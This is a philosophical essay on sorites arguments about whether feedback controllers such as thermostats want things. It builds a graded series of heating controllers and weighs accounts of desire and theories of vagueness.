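# Stepwise (sorites) arguments about feedback control and wanting

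## Thermostats, wanting and little-by-little arguments

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Most people would say that a person in the room who wants to be warm has a desire and the thermostat has none, although both respond to cold by getting the heating to come on. Engineers can build every sort of machine between these two cases, such as a thermostat that stores yesterday's temperatures, one that learns when the household comes home, or one that compares fuel prices before the winter. Suppose a thousand small changes of this kind lead from controller 0, a bare thermostat, to controller 1,000, a machine that plainly wants things. No single change seems large enough to turn a machine that wants nothing into one that wants something. But if no change does, controller 1,000 wants nothing either.

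Philosophers call this a sorites argument: an argument that moves by many tiny, seemingly harmless steps from a clear truth to an absurd conclusion. The usual examples concern heaps, baldness and height. Applying the pattern to wanting takes some preparation, because people disagree about what wanting is in a way that they do not disagree about what a heap is. (To want something and to have a desire for it are the same thing here.)

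### Feedback control

Feedback control means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the difference. Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* introduces it with a household furnace. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the occupant chooses a target, called the setpoint. A controller computes the difference between the setpoint and the sensor's reading, and an actuator, here the furnace, changes the temperature.

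In the chapter's example, it is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 55°F until six in the morning, when the setting rises to 65°F. The gas valve opens and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. The room warms to slightly above 65°F, the furnace cuts out, the room cools to slightly below 65°F, and the cycle repeats. Without this small margin on either side of the setting, the controller would turn the heater on and off so rapidly that the switch would wear out, as *Operation of the Control Loop* explains for a water heater.

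The advantage of measuring is easiest to see in the textbook's second example, a car's cruise control. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5 mph. A controller that ignores the speedometer and aims at 65 mph simply fixes the throttle at 6.5 degrees, and on a 1% slope the car drops to 60 mph. A feedback controller instead sets the throttle at ten times the gap between the target and the measured speed. If r is the target, y the actual speed, u the throttle angle and w the slope in per cent, then

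- y = 10u − 5w
- u = 10(r − y)
- and therefore y = (100r − 5w) / 101.

The same slope now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5, though even on level ground the car settles at about 64.4 mph, just short of 65. The multiplier of ten is the controller's gain, and an engineer could as easily have chosen 10.1 or 10.01. Controllers can therefore differ by arbitrarily small amounts, and a sorites argument requires such small steps.

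Engineers often call the setpoint the "desired temperature" or "desired speed". This does not show whether the machine wants anything, because the desire belongs to the occupant or the driver. The case is a little less simple with the newer thermostats that Pearson also describes, which use a motion detector to detect whether anybody is home and calculate from the recorded patterns what the temperature should be over the day. These machines supply part of their own target, although they still do so on behalf of the people in the house.

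### Three accounts of wanting

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This simple version implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that includes belief, in which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about.

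A second account, which Timothy Schroeder develops from an idea of Fred Dretske's, ties desire to reward-based learning. On this account, a creature desires something when it uses representations of that thing to drive such learning, an unconscious process that Schroeder locates in the brain's dopamine system. This implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, and many find this hard to accept.

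The third account starts from interpretation. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy of treating a system as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett states his test for belief, but it extends naturally to desire. On the extended test, a thing has the beliefs and desires that the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it.

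These accounts give different answers about the plain thermostat. It is disposed to bring the room to 65°F, so the simplest action-based account, if it applies to machines at all, implies that it wants to. On the version that adds belief, the answer depends on whether a thermostat believes anything. On the learning-based account, the plain thermostat wants nothing because it learns nothing. A learning thermostat has a stronger case, though it is doubtful that adjusting a schedule to when people come and go amounts to learning from reward.

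Dennett applies the intentional stance to thermostats, writing that one will turn off the boiler when it "comes to believe" the room has reached the desired temperature. He also calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention, and when he retells the idea in Philosophy Now he puts the thermostat's "wants" in quotation marks. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should have drawn a firmer distinction. For Bennett, talk of wanting is legitimate only where it groups together episodes that have nothing simpler in common. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and the only description that covers all these episodes is that the animal is doing something likely to get it food. The thermostat closes a switch when the temperature falls below 65°F, and that rule covers everything it does.

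Bennett acknowledges that his condition makes the justification for speaking of wants a matter of degree. He adds that with any matter of degree, some things can fall below the scale entirely. This is important for the stepwise argument, which has to start from something that clearly has no wants. Someone can hold that wanting comes in degrees and still hold that a thermostat has no wants.

None of the accounts obviously has a cut-off, whether for how reliable a disposition must be and across how many situations, how much learning is enough, or how much an interpretation must improve one's predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about holistic theories, the family that includes Dennett's kind of account. On these theories, a creature has a desire if it shows enough of a list of desire-like features, and "enough" is often somewhat vague. Choosing an account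 therefore changes which machines are the clear cases, but probably leaves some unclear ones.

### What someone wants, and whether it wants at all

Desires can also be vague in another way, which is easy to confuse with the first. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, gives the example of Pierre, who wants some champagne. Even if "some" and "champagne" were precise, there would seem to be no exact quantity at which his desire becomes satisfied. In another of her examples, Smith wants to make coffee so that he can wake up. If a certain number of grains is enough for his purposes, then surely one grain fewer is enough too. But if Smith instead wants to use the coffee to tip a finely calibrated balance with twenty quarters on the other pan, one grain may well make the difference, and nobody is tempted to deny it.

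Graff defines a new term to show that the trouble lies in Smith's purpose and not in the word "purpose". Something is one of Smith's purposes* if and only if he has typed into his electronic diary that he intends to do it and has not since typed that he no longer does. It is then clear whether making coffee is among his purposes*, but the puzzle about the grains remains.

A person who would like the room "fairly warm" clearly has a desire, though what she wants is vague. A thermostat set to 65°F has a precise target, but we can doubt whether it wants anything. The stepwise argument about controllers concerns only whether a thing wants at all, so making the target more precise does not help answer that question.

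Reports of desires can also be loose without being vague. In *Specifying Desires* (2012), Fiona is said to want to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. The report leaves out details that could be added, and again there is no question whether she has a desire.

### The heap

Historians usually credit the original sorites puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap does not seem to make it one. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and continuing this way leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) notes that the reasoning works equally well backwards. A million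 grains make a heap, and taking one away never seems to matter, so a single grain makes a heap. The Greek Sceptics used the puzzle against the Stoics, who claimed to have knowledge.

An argument must meet three conditions to be a sorites argument:

- There must be a finite series of cases, ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. For "heap" this is the number of grains, and for "tall" it is height.
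- Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, or so little that nobody can tell them apart.
- The word must be true of the case at one end of the series and false of the case at the other.

For heaps, all of these conditions are easy to meet. For wanting, the last condition is fairly easy to meet, and so is the second, because a controller can be adjusted finely. Finding the right dimension is much harder. We can count grains, but it is not obvious what to count or measure to decide whether a machine wants something.

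The second condition depends on tolerance, the philosopher Crispin Wright's term for the supposed feature of a word by which very small differences never affect whether it applies. If "heap" really had this feature, the absurd conclusion would follow. Small steps alone do not make a word seem tolerant. Graff points out that if someone keeps tugging your ear you will eventually get angry, and that it is rather arbitrary which tug does it. Nobody infers that no number of tugs would make you angry. People readily accept that one tug was the last straw, even if they could not have predicted which one. It is much harder to accept that there is a single grain whose removal means there is no longer a heap, and one can reasonably ask whether wanting is more like being a heap or getting angry.

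A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. An entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose height is 1.8 metres, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. His height is already known, so measuring him again would not settle the question, and neither would more thought about the meaning of "tall". Borderline cases also tend to draw "competing verdicts", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts it. It is usually unclear where the borderline cases begin and end, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

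Many philosophers define vagueness by its borderline cases, but Graff doubts that this is right. One can imagine a word with a precisely bounded gap between the things it applies to and the things it does not. Everything in the gap would be a borderline case, but no one would be tempted to think that a tiny difference never matters, because at the edge of the gap it would. The paradox therefore seems to depend on tolerance, the idea that such a difference never matters, and pointing out that some machines are borderline wanters does not by itself explain what went wrong in the argument.

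### Three ways to write the argument

Let F(n) stand for "n grains do not make a heap". The conditional form lists every step separately:

- F(1)
- If F(1), then F(2)
- If F(2), then F(3)
- and so on, up to: if F(999,999), then F(1,000,000)
- Therefore F(1,000,000)

The argument uses only one rule of inference, modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". It applies this rule 999,999 times, and anyone who accepts the premises and the rule has no obvious place to stop.

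The inductive form replaces the long list with one general premise:

- F(1)
- For every n, if F(n), then F(n + 1): ∀n (F(n) → F(n + 1))
- Therefore F(n) for every n: ∀n F(n)

In the argument about controllers, the general premise becomes the step premise that if one member of the series does not want anything, neither does the next.

The line-drawing form begins from two claims that nobody disputes and arrives at something surprising:

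- F(1)
- Not every number of grains fails to make a heap: ¬∀n F(n)
- Therefore, for some n, n grains do not make a heap and n + 1 grains do: ∃n (F(n) ∧ ¬F(n + 1))

The reasoning relies on the fact that any nonempty set of counting numbers has a smallest member. Some numbers of grains make a heap, so there is a smallest such number. It is not 1, so there is a counting number just below it, and that many grains do not make a heap.

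This last form shows why the paradox is hard to escape. The natural response to the inductive form is to reject its general premise, but in classical logic the denial of that premise is equivalent to the conclusion of the line-drawing form. Someone who denies that one grain never matters seems to be saying that somewhere one grain does. Graff lists the questions this raises. Must there be a sharp boundary? If the general premise is not true, why can nobody say which of its instances fails, even knowing all the relevant facts? And why did the premise seem so plausible?

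Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries but that nobody can know where they are. Supervaluationists count a sentence with a vague word as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Degree theorists allow a sentence to be true to a degree between 0 and 1, so "this controller wants something" could be partly true.

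## Building a series of controllers from a thermostat to a machine that wants

The hard part of a sorites argument about wanting is finding a series of machines in which each differs only slightly from the next, and in a way that bears on wanting. Several authors have described a path from simple devices or single cells up to creatures with desires, mostly to persuade readers that there is no sharp line along the way. None of these paths quite meets the conditions for a sorites argument, but their defects are a good guide to building one that does.

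### Paths that other authors have described

Dennett starts with the ordinary thermostat and improves it. The original mechanism has so little contact with the world that someone could unhook it from the boiler and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett gives it a kind of eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that the occupants can tell it how cold they are. He adds enough knowledge of geography for it to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. Finally, it chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping.

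Each addition makes the machine less suitable for any other job. A device that recognises shivering people and compares fuel dealers would be no use for regulating a train, and Dennett thinks this is why it becomes more and more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He finds "no magic moment" in the transition from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it. The differences are all of degree, though he stresses that the degree is very great. He is discussing representation, but the argument also applies to wanting, because to predict which fuel the machine will buy, we have to attribute preferences to it as well as beliefs.

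*The Road to Wanting*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts below the thermostat, with a rock. A rock rolling down a hill does not show what they call "wantlike" behaviour, but they would start to describe it that way if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines on the way to the bottom. A thermostat's behaviour is wantlike because it keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in many kinds of weather. However, it does not predict consequences, search among possible actions or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps running the heater.

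The next step up in the series is the golden digger wasp. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to inspect it, comes out again and pulls the cricket in. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

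Yudkowsky and Soares say that the second wasp behaves as though she can learn from experience, but allow that she may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes, since a large mental gap between two colonies of one species would be strange. In a series of controllers, too, a very small internal difference can produce a striking difference in behaviour, so a sudden change in behaviour does not prove that a machine has acquired a new kind of mind.

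Yudkowsky and Soares place the beaver above the wasp. They say they are not beaver experts, but speculate that a beaver can treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work. If its first twigs are rotten, it could expect similar twigs to break and look for different ones. They argue from evolution that the change from fixed recipes to planning is gradual. If extra flexibility had brought no benefit until brains reached the human level, a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's, because larger brains use more energy. This is a good reason to expect many useful brains of intermediate flexibility. It is weaker evidence about whether wanting has a threshold, because a small improvement could be useful on either side of one.

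The biologist Michael Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, describes how a human being starts as an egg cell, which looks like nothing more than chemistry and physics, and slowly becomes an adult with hopes and dreams. In Big Think's interview *The science of the “self”*, he says that developmental biology offers no place to draw a sharp line between the egg cell and the adult. He also applies the same reasoning to earlier generations of human ancestors, where it is implausible that one set of parents lacked some mental capacity and their child suddenly had it.

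This series has the best upper end of the three, because nobody doubts that adults want things. Its steps can also be as small as anyone likes, since there are roughly 590 million seconds between conception and an eighteenth birthday. Its weakness is that almost everything changes at once. Each day of development brings new cells, new connections between them and new experiences, so an observer who suspected that a particular day was important could not say which change made it so. The lower end is also less simple than it looks. Levin describes single cells that hold their acidity steady by feedback, and reports that even networks of genes can learn associations as Pavlov's dogs did.

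### Why adding whole parts does not work

Dennett's additions are much too large for a sorites argument, because few people would insist that giving a machine a working eye could never make the difference between wanting and not wanting. He notes that a general-purpose visual system, rather than just a detector of shivering objects, would require "vast complications" inside the machine. He adds that a ten per cent increase in an ability, such as the number of words a machine has to recognise, tends to multiply the machine's internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Improvements in ability that look equal may therefore require very different amounts of new machinery.

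Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known classification of artificial agents has the same problem, as Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, summarise it. At the bottom are simple reflex agents, such as thermostats, which follow fixed rules. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of where it has already been is a model-based reflex agent. A goal-based agent, such as a robot taxi, compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time, and a utility-based agent scores the routes for time, cost and comfort and takes the best. (Russell and Norvig treat learning agents as a further category.)

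Adlam and colleagues reserve the word "agency" for something close to the utility-based agent. It must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate its possible actions, and reliably perform the one with the best expected result. Whether or not they are right, their position is not paradoxical, because neighboring controllers in the series differ enough for a boundary to fall between them.

An engineer can avoid this by putting every part into every machine and varying only how much each part affects what the machine does. The engineer can then introduce a new ability in two hundred small steps.

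### The numbered series

Suppose an engineer makes 1,001 copies of one heating machine and numbers them from 0 to 1,000. Each copy has a thermometer, a gas heater, a weaker electric heater and the same computer. When the room is cold, the machine chooses between the gas heater, the electric heater and leaving both off. It takes whichever option has the highest score, and a tie goes to the gas heater. The factory sets the scores at 10 for gas, 5 for electric and 3 for leaving both off, because that saves fuel.

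The copies differ only in the settings of six dials. The engineer turns up one dial at a time and leaves it at its highest setting for the rest of the series.

| Controllers | Dial | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | m: how much past temperatures count | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0045 |
| 201 to 400 | a: the learning rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 401 to 600 | p: how much prediction counts | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
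| 601 to 800 | d: how much the present worth of an outcome counts | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 801 to 900 | g: the weight of a second goal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 901 to 1,000 | h: how far ahead the machine plans | 1 day | 101 days | 1 day |

Controller 0 has every dial at its lowest setting and behaves like a bare thermostat. It compares the latest temperature with its target of 65°F, allows a margin of one degree either way, and lights the gas heater when the room is too cold.

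The first dial introduces memory in the form of a running average. Each minute the machine takes a new reading x and updates its record M of the temperature:

- new M = m × old M + (1 − m) × x

The controller heats when M is below 64°F. Suppose M is 65 and a draught brings the reading down to 55. Controller 0 gives no weight to the old M, so M drops to 55 and the heater comes on at once. In controller 200 the new M is 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 55 = 64, so the heater stays off for another minute and comes on only if the draught continues, which lowers M to 63.1. The new M would differ by less than a twentieth of a degree between neighbouring controllers in this stretch.

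The second dial introduces learning. At the end of each cold evening the machine awards itself points, r. It gives 10 if there was somebody at home and the room reached 65°F within an hour, 5 if the room got halfway there, and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts the score V of the option it used:

- new V = old V + a × (r − old V)

If the gas burner is blocked, r is 0 every evening. In controller 400, where a is 0.2, the score for gas falls from 10 to 8, then to 6.4, 5.12 and 4.1. That is below the electric heater's score of 5, so the machine uses the electric heater from the fifth evening. Controller 300 switches after seven failures. Controller 200 never switches and keeps trying to light the blocked burner every evening, much like the thermostat with the stuck thermometer.

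Controllers 401 to 600 introduce prediction. Until now the only prediction involved was the engineer's, who expected that lighting a heater would warm the room. These controllers contain a model that gives the chance of each outcome if the machine takes a particular action. The predicted score P of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's chance multiplied by its worth. Adlam and colleagues illustrate the formula with a walk to campus. If rain has a probability of 0.8, and the walk is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The controller mixes this predicted score with the score it has learned from experience:

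- total score = (1 − p) × V + p × P

Suppose the gauge shows that the gas tank is empty. The gas heater's learned score is still 10, but its predicted score is 0. The electric heater's scores are both 5. Controller 500 gives gas a total of 5, which ties with the electric heater, so it uses the gas heater and the room stays cold. Controller 501 uses the electric heater right away.

Each situation has its own switching point, and these are scattered across the stretch, so the change does not mark a boundary. If the gauge is unreliable and there is a 0.2 chance that some gas remains, for example, the predicted score for gas is 2 and the change comes at controller 526.

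Controllers 601 to 800 are the first that can change course when an outcome loses its value. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the human version in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on reinforcement learning (learning from reward). He thinks the brain adds points to any plan that leads to food when a person is hungry, and subtracts points when the person is too full. A creature could also learn from reward alone that eating is good when hungry and bad when full, but more slowly and with more trial and error.

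In the heating machine, the outcome is a warm room. The machine has a stored worth for it, which starts at 10 and changes only through learning, and a present worth, which is 10 when the motion detector shows that people are at home and 0 when they are away:

- worth = (1 − d) × stored worth + d × present worth

Suppose the family goes on holiday. Controller 600 uses only the stored worth. After each evening of heating an empty house, it gets no points and the stored worth falls by a fifth, so it heats the house for six evenings before the worth of warmth drops below the 3 points for leaving the heaters off. Controller 700 heats the house for three evenings. From controller 741 onwards, the machines do not heat the empty house at all.

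An ordinary thermostat with a motion detector can also switch off in an empty house, if an engineer has programmed that one rule. Controller 800 instead assigns a lower value to the warm room itself when the house is empty, which lowers the value of every action that its model predicts will warm the room. It therefore uses neither the gas heater nor the electric one. This comes close to meeting Bennett's condition for saying that a system wants something.

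The last two hundred machines have competing goals and longer plans. The engineer adds these separately so that each step changes only one thing. The second goal, keeping frost out of a greenhouse, is worth 15 × g. If there is only enough fuel to heat one building on a freezing night, controllers up to 866 heat the house and those from 867 onwards heat the greenhouse. The final dial sets how many days ahead the machine plans when it orders fuel. If the dealer is going to raise his prices in sixty days, controllers from 959 onwards stock up early, and those before them do not look far enough ahead to do so.

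By stipulation, controllers 0 to 200 clearly want nothing, controllers 800 to 1,000 clearly want something, and controllers 201 to 799 are intermediate. The accounts of wanting that philosophers favour give this division some support. One short rule still covers everything controller 200 does, it learns nothing from reward, and describing it as having desires hardly improves anyone's predictions. Controller 800 takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the result with the highest worth, and describing it as wanting a warm house when people are at home predicts its behaviour well in untried situations. It also still adjusts its scores by reward, and the reward depends on warming the house for somebody, which is roughly what the learning-based account requires. However, with the dials for prediction and present worth at their highest settings, those learned scores no longer affect what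 it does.

Controller 0's computer already contains a model and a planner, but they have no influence on the heaters, so they seem no more relevant than a switched-off computer on the shelf next to an ordinary thermostat. Someone might still object that their presence means controller 0 is not a bare thermostat. This objection is stronger for people who locate desires in a system's internal workings, such as Byrnes, who uses "desires" to mean actual parts of the algorithm and not just a useful way of describing behaviour. But even he defines desires as whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another, and the idle planner in controller 0 never does that.

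### From no learning to a little learning

The step from controller 200 to controller 201 raises the learning rate from 0 to 0.001, a change as small as any other in its stretch of the series. After one evening with a blocked burner, controller 201 lowers its score for gas from 10 to 9.99, while controller 200 keeps its score at 10.

This small difference accumulates. Controller 200 will never stop trying the blocked burner, while Controller 201 will switch to the electric heater after 693 failures, or nearly two years at one failure per evening. Any positive learning rate eventually produces the switch. At a rate of 0.0001, it comes after 6,932 evenings, or about nineteen years. Several other dials also start at zero, but the effects of their first steps do not accumulate. For example, giving prediction a weight of 0.005 can tip a nearly tied choice, but it has no further effect however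 long the machine runs.

It is tempting to conclude that learning is something new in kind, and that the engineer has slipped it in under cover of a small number. But the learning rule has the same form as the running average in controllers 1 to 200. We can rewrite the update of the temperature record as

- new M = old M + (1 − m) × (x − old M)

and this is the learning rule with a rate of 1 − m. Controller 200 updates its temperature record at a rate of 0.1, which is exactly the rate at which controller 300 updates its scores. If there is a difference in kind, it must therefore lie in what the machine updates. Controller 200 revises an estimate of how warm the room is, and controller 201 also revises what it will do about it.

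A real machine blurs the contrast further. If its computer keeps scores to one decimal place, it will round 9.99 back to 10, and controller 201 will behave exactly like controller 200 for ever. The first machine whose scores change comes a few places later, at a point that depends on how the computer rounds. Machines also wear out. If the heater lasts fifteen years, a learning rate of 0.0001 makes no difference to this choice during its lifetime. So if we care only about what a machine does before it breaks, the engineer can start with learning rates too small to have any effect. But any rate above zero still gives the machine a different rule from a rate of zero, which matters if we care about the rule it follows.

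The engineer could rearrange the series to avoid the step. One option is to give every machine some learning from the start. There would then be no step from zero, but controller 0 would be a thermostat that learns from reward, and on the learning-based account of desire it might already want something. Another is to let every machine learn at the full rate in the background and phase in how much its learned scores affect its choices. With the burner blocked, the learned score for gas would sink towards 0, but the machine would go on using gas until the learned score carried more than half the weight. No tiny change would turn "never" into "eventually". Someone who thinks learning is special could still ask whether the decisive step is from learning that has no effect on choice to learning that has a little.

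However the engineer arranges the series, the size of the number 0.001 is not enough to show that controller 201 wants nothing if controller 200 wants nothing. Anyone who says so also needs a reason to think that learning of this sort is not a real dividing line.

### Faults of badly built series

The argument needs a series whose ends are undisputed, but people disagree about the thermostat. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a paper on AI agents, firmly classes it as a non-agent. It says a thermostat carries a setpoint "and little else", and compares the temperature with the setpoint without weighing how much the difference matters in the circumstances. Levin (2022) takes the opposite view in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*. He argues that true preferences, whatever they are, must have evolved from primitive versions, and he proposes simple feedback loops as the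 "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity.

If Levin is right, controller 0 already has very slight preferences, so the argument cannot start from the premise that it wants nothing. The series could start instead with a heater on a timer, which switches on and off regardless of the temperature. Even this may not satisfy Levin, who thinks that a kind of goal-directedness exists throughout physics. But he does not attribute minds to everything. He would not say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because basic thermodynamics explains the flask's behaviour at least as well as any theory of its mind.

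Some people may also dispute the upper end. Levin mentions the view that only living, evolved things have motivation of their own, while software merely behaves as if it cared. Someone who holds this view will deny that controller 1,000 wants anything, and would also deny it of a language-model agent at the end of a similar series. The egg-to-adult series, though untidy, is a better choice for such a person.

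Oversized steps are the most obvious fault, but they can be hard to see because equal steps on a dial can have very unequal effects. Controller 201 takes 693 evenings to give up on a blocked burner and controller 202 takes 347, whereas controllers 399 and 400 both take four. The engineer could even this out by placing more controllers at the low end of the learning dial, but a smooth scale does not guarantee smooth results. Levin regards the growth of mental capacities as continuous, yet he says that it includes phase transitions that bring in new abilities.

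Changing two things at once causes a different problem. If the engineer had turned learning up and memory down at the same time, controller 300 would be closer to a wanter than controller 299 in one respect and further away in another, and it would be unclear whether the machines were in order. And if someone suspected that a particular step was decisive, they could not tell which of the two changes was responsible.

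Finally, the quantity that varies may have nothing to do with wanting. If an engineer lined up a thousand thermostats in order of price, no small increase in price would turn a thermostat that wants nothing into one that wants something, but only because no increase of any size would.

A harder case is Levin's series of hybrids, which runs from robots with a few living brain cells to human brains that drive assistive devices. He asks how many living cells a robot would need before the whole system truly cared about anything, and answers that no percentage could be enough because there is no threshold. This is a problem for people who think that only living things really care. But Levin also holds that minds do not depend on any special material. If so, the percentage of living cells does not determine whether a system wants anything, and arranging the hybrids by that percentage no more ranks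 them by wanting than arranging the thermostats by price does.

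## Stating the argument and choosing among its conclusions

### The argument in both directions

Let W(n) stand for "controller n wants something". The upward argument starts from the bare thermostat:

- Controller 0 wants nothing: ¬W(0)
- For every n from 0 to 999, if controller n wants nothing, neither does the next one: ¬W(n) → ¬W(n + 1)
- Therefore controller 1,000 wants nothing: ¬W(1,000)

The downward argument starts from the machine that plainly wants things:

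- Controller 1,000 wants something: W(1,000)
- For every n from 0 to 999, if controller n + 1 wants something, so does the one before it: W(n + 1) → W(n)
- Therefore controller 0 wants something: W(0)

The two general premises are equivalent in classical logic, though they sound different, because "if A, then B" always has the same truth value as "if not B, then not A". Anyone who accepts the step premise to argue upward has therefore also accepted the one needed to argue downward, and can only choose where to start.

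Sorites arguments generally come in such pairs, as the philosopher Santiago Amaya points out in *“Free Will” is Vague*. The heap argument, for example, works both by adding grains and by taking them away. Even someone with no opinion about either conclusion can see that something has gone wrong.

These three claims cannot all be true: controller 0 wants nothing, controller 1,000 wants something, and the step premise holds. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, lists the feasible responses to any argument of this kind. We can reject the premise that tiny steps never matter, reject the reasoning as invalid, or accept the paradoxical conclusion.

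People sometimes use the argument as a slippery slope instead. Someone might warn that if we say controller 1,000 wants something, we will have to say the same of thermostats, and conclude that controller 1,000 wants nothing. Asgeirsson's example is an argument that moves in small steps from the claim that abortion is permissible at some time after conception to the claim that it is permissible just before birth. Those who use it reject the second claim and conclude that the first is false too. He replies that this reasoning, applied consistently, implies that nothing is permissible. Similarly, if we applied the reasoning about thermostats to the series that runs from an adult human back to an egg cell, we would have to conclude that adults want nothing.

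### Four conclusions

Someone who has followed the argument in one direction or the other might draw any of these conclusions:

- Nothing wants anything.
- Everything with feedback control wants something.
- Some things want and others do not, but there is no sharp line between them.
- The difference between things that want and things that do not is one of degree.

The upward argument reaches only controller 1,000, which is a heating machine, so it does not establish that nothing wants anything. To include people, we would need another series that ends with a person, and a step premise for that series. Even then, the conclusion would be no more certain than the premises, and few people are as sure of a thousand claims about tiny adjustments as they are that they have wanted a drink of water. Asgeirsson notes that some philosophers accept the corresponding conclusion about vague words in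 general, and hold that there are no heaps, bald men or clouds. Anyone who accepts it only about wanting has to explain why the same reasoning fails for heaps.

The downward argument reaches controller 0. It is a fairly small further step to say that cruise controls and water heaters also want something, since they seem to resemble controller 0 in every way that matters. The difficulty is stopping there. Suppose the engineer builds two hundred more machines below controller 0, in which a timetable gradually replaces the thermometer. The timetable supplies the figure 60 at hours when the heater should be on and 70 when it should be off, and the machine acts on the temperature

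- s × thermometer reading + (1 − s) × timetable figure

where s falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.005. The last machine is a heater on a timer, and it uses no feedback at all. If tiny steps never matter, the timer wants something too. Someone who says that everything with feedback wants and nothing else does has therefore drawn a line where s reaches zero, and needs to explain why a tiny change can matter there and nowhere higher up.

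"There is a difference, but no sharp line" is probably the most popular of the four, and it is also the hardest to state consistently. The first half simply combines the starting points of the two arguments: controller 0 wants nothing and controller 1,000 wants something. Read literally, the second half says that no controller that wants nothing stands next to one that wants something:

- ¬∃n (¬W(n) ∧ W(n + 1))

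In classical logic this is the step premise again, so it contradicts the first half. To hold both halves, we have to add something that the argument's premises do not supply. We might mean only that nobody could ever find the line, as epistemicists do, or that no particular step is definitely the line, as supervaluationists do. Or we might say, with degree theorists, that "controller n wants something" becomes true gradually.

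The last conclusion, that the difference is one of degree, does not follow from the smallness of the steps either. Amaya considers the phrase "accepted to college". Applicants meet the conditions to different degrees, but the line is sharp and every accepted applicant is equally accepted. All adults may likewise be equally adult, though the point at which a child becomes an adult is vague. Some things also come in degrees but have a sharp starting point. A bank account can hold more or less money, but there is an exact difference between some and none. So a person can believe that wanting has a vague boundary without believing that it comes in degrees, and vice versa.

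The strength of a desire is also different from the degree to which something is a wanter. A person who has only a slight desire for coffee is not therefore less of a wanter. In the numbered series, the dial g sets how strongly the machine favours the greenhouse. Turning it down would weaken one of the machine's desires, if it has any, without obviously making the machine less of a wanter. The claim that the difference is one of degree concerns only whether some controllers are more fully wanters than others, and it needs support from an account of wanting.

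### Why continuity does not show sameness

Someone who argues that a thermostat and a person are basically the same because there is no jump between them is relying on near sameness, which can hold between all the neighbours in a series without holding between its ends. Exact sameness is different, since if one stick is exactly as long as a second, and the second is exactly as long as a third, then the first and third are the same length. Neighbouring controllers between 600 and 800 differ by only 0.005 in how much the present worth of a warm room counts, yet controller 600 heats an empty house for six evenings and controller 800 does not heat it at all.

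Gradual change can even produce a new kind of ability. *A twofold tale of one mind*, a paper on how minds that can make true or false claims relate to simpler ones, argues that new capacities can differ in kind from earlier ones without any inexplicable jump in the processes that produced them. Similarly, a pan of water heated steadily on a stove boils at 100°C but not at 90°C.

The opposite mistake is to infer from the large difference between the ends that one of the steps must be large. Classical logic does imply that somewhere in the series a controller that wants nothing stands next to one that wants something. But the physical difference between those two machines could be as small as any other in the series, so evidence that no step is large is not by itself evidence against a sharp boundary for the word "wants".

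### McCarthy and Searle on thermostats

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribes beliefs to thermostats without any stepwise argument. He calls it legitimate to ascribe a mental quality to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when doing so helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribes three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes to it one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no opinion about the weather or whether the heat is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

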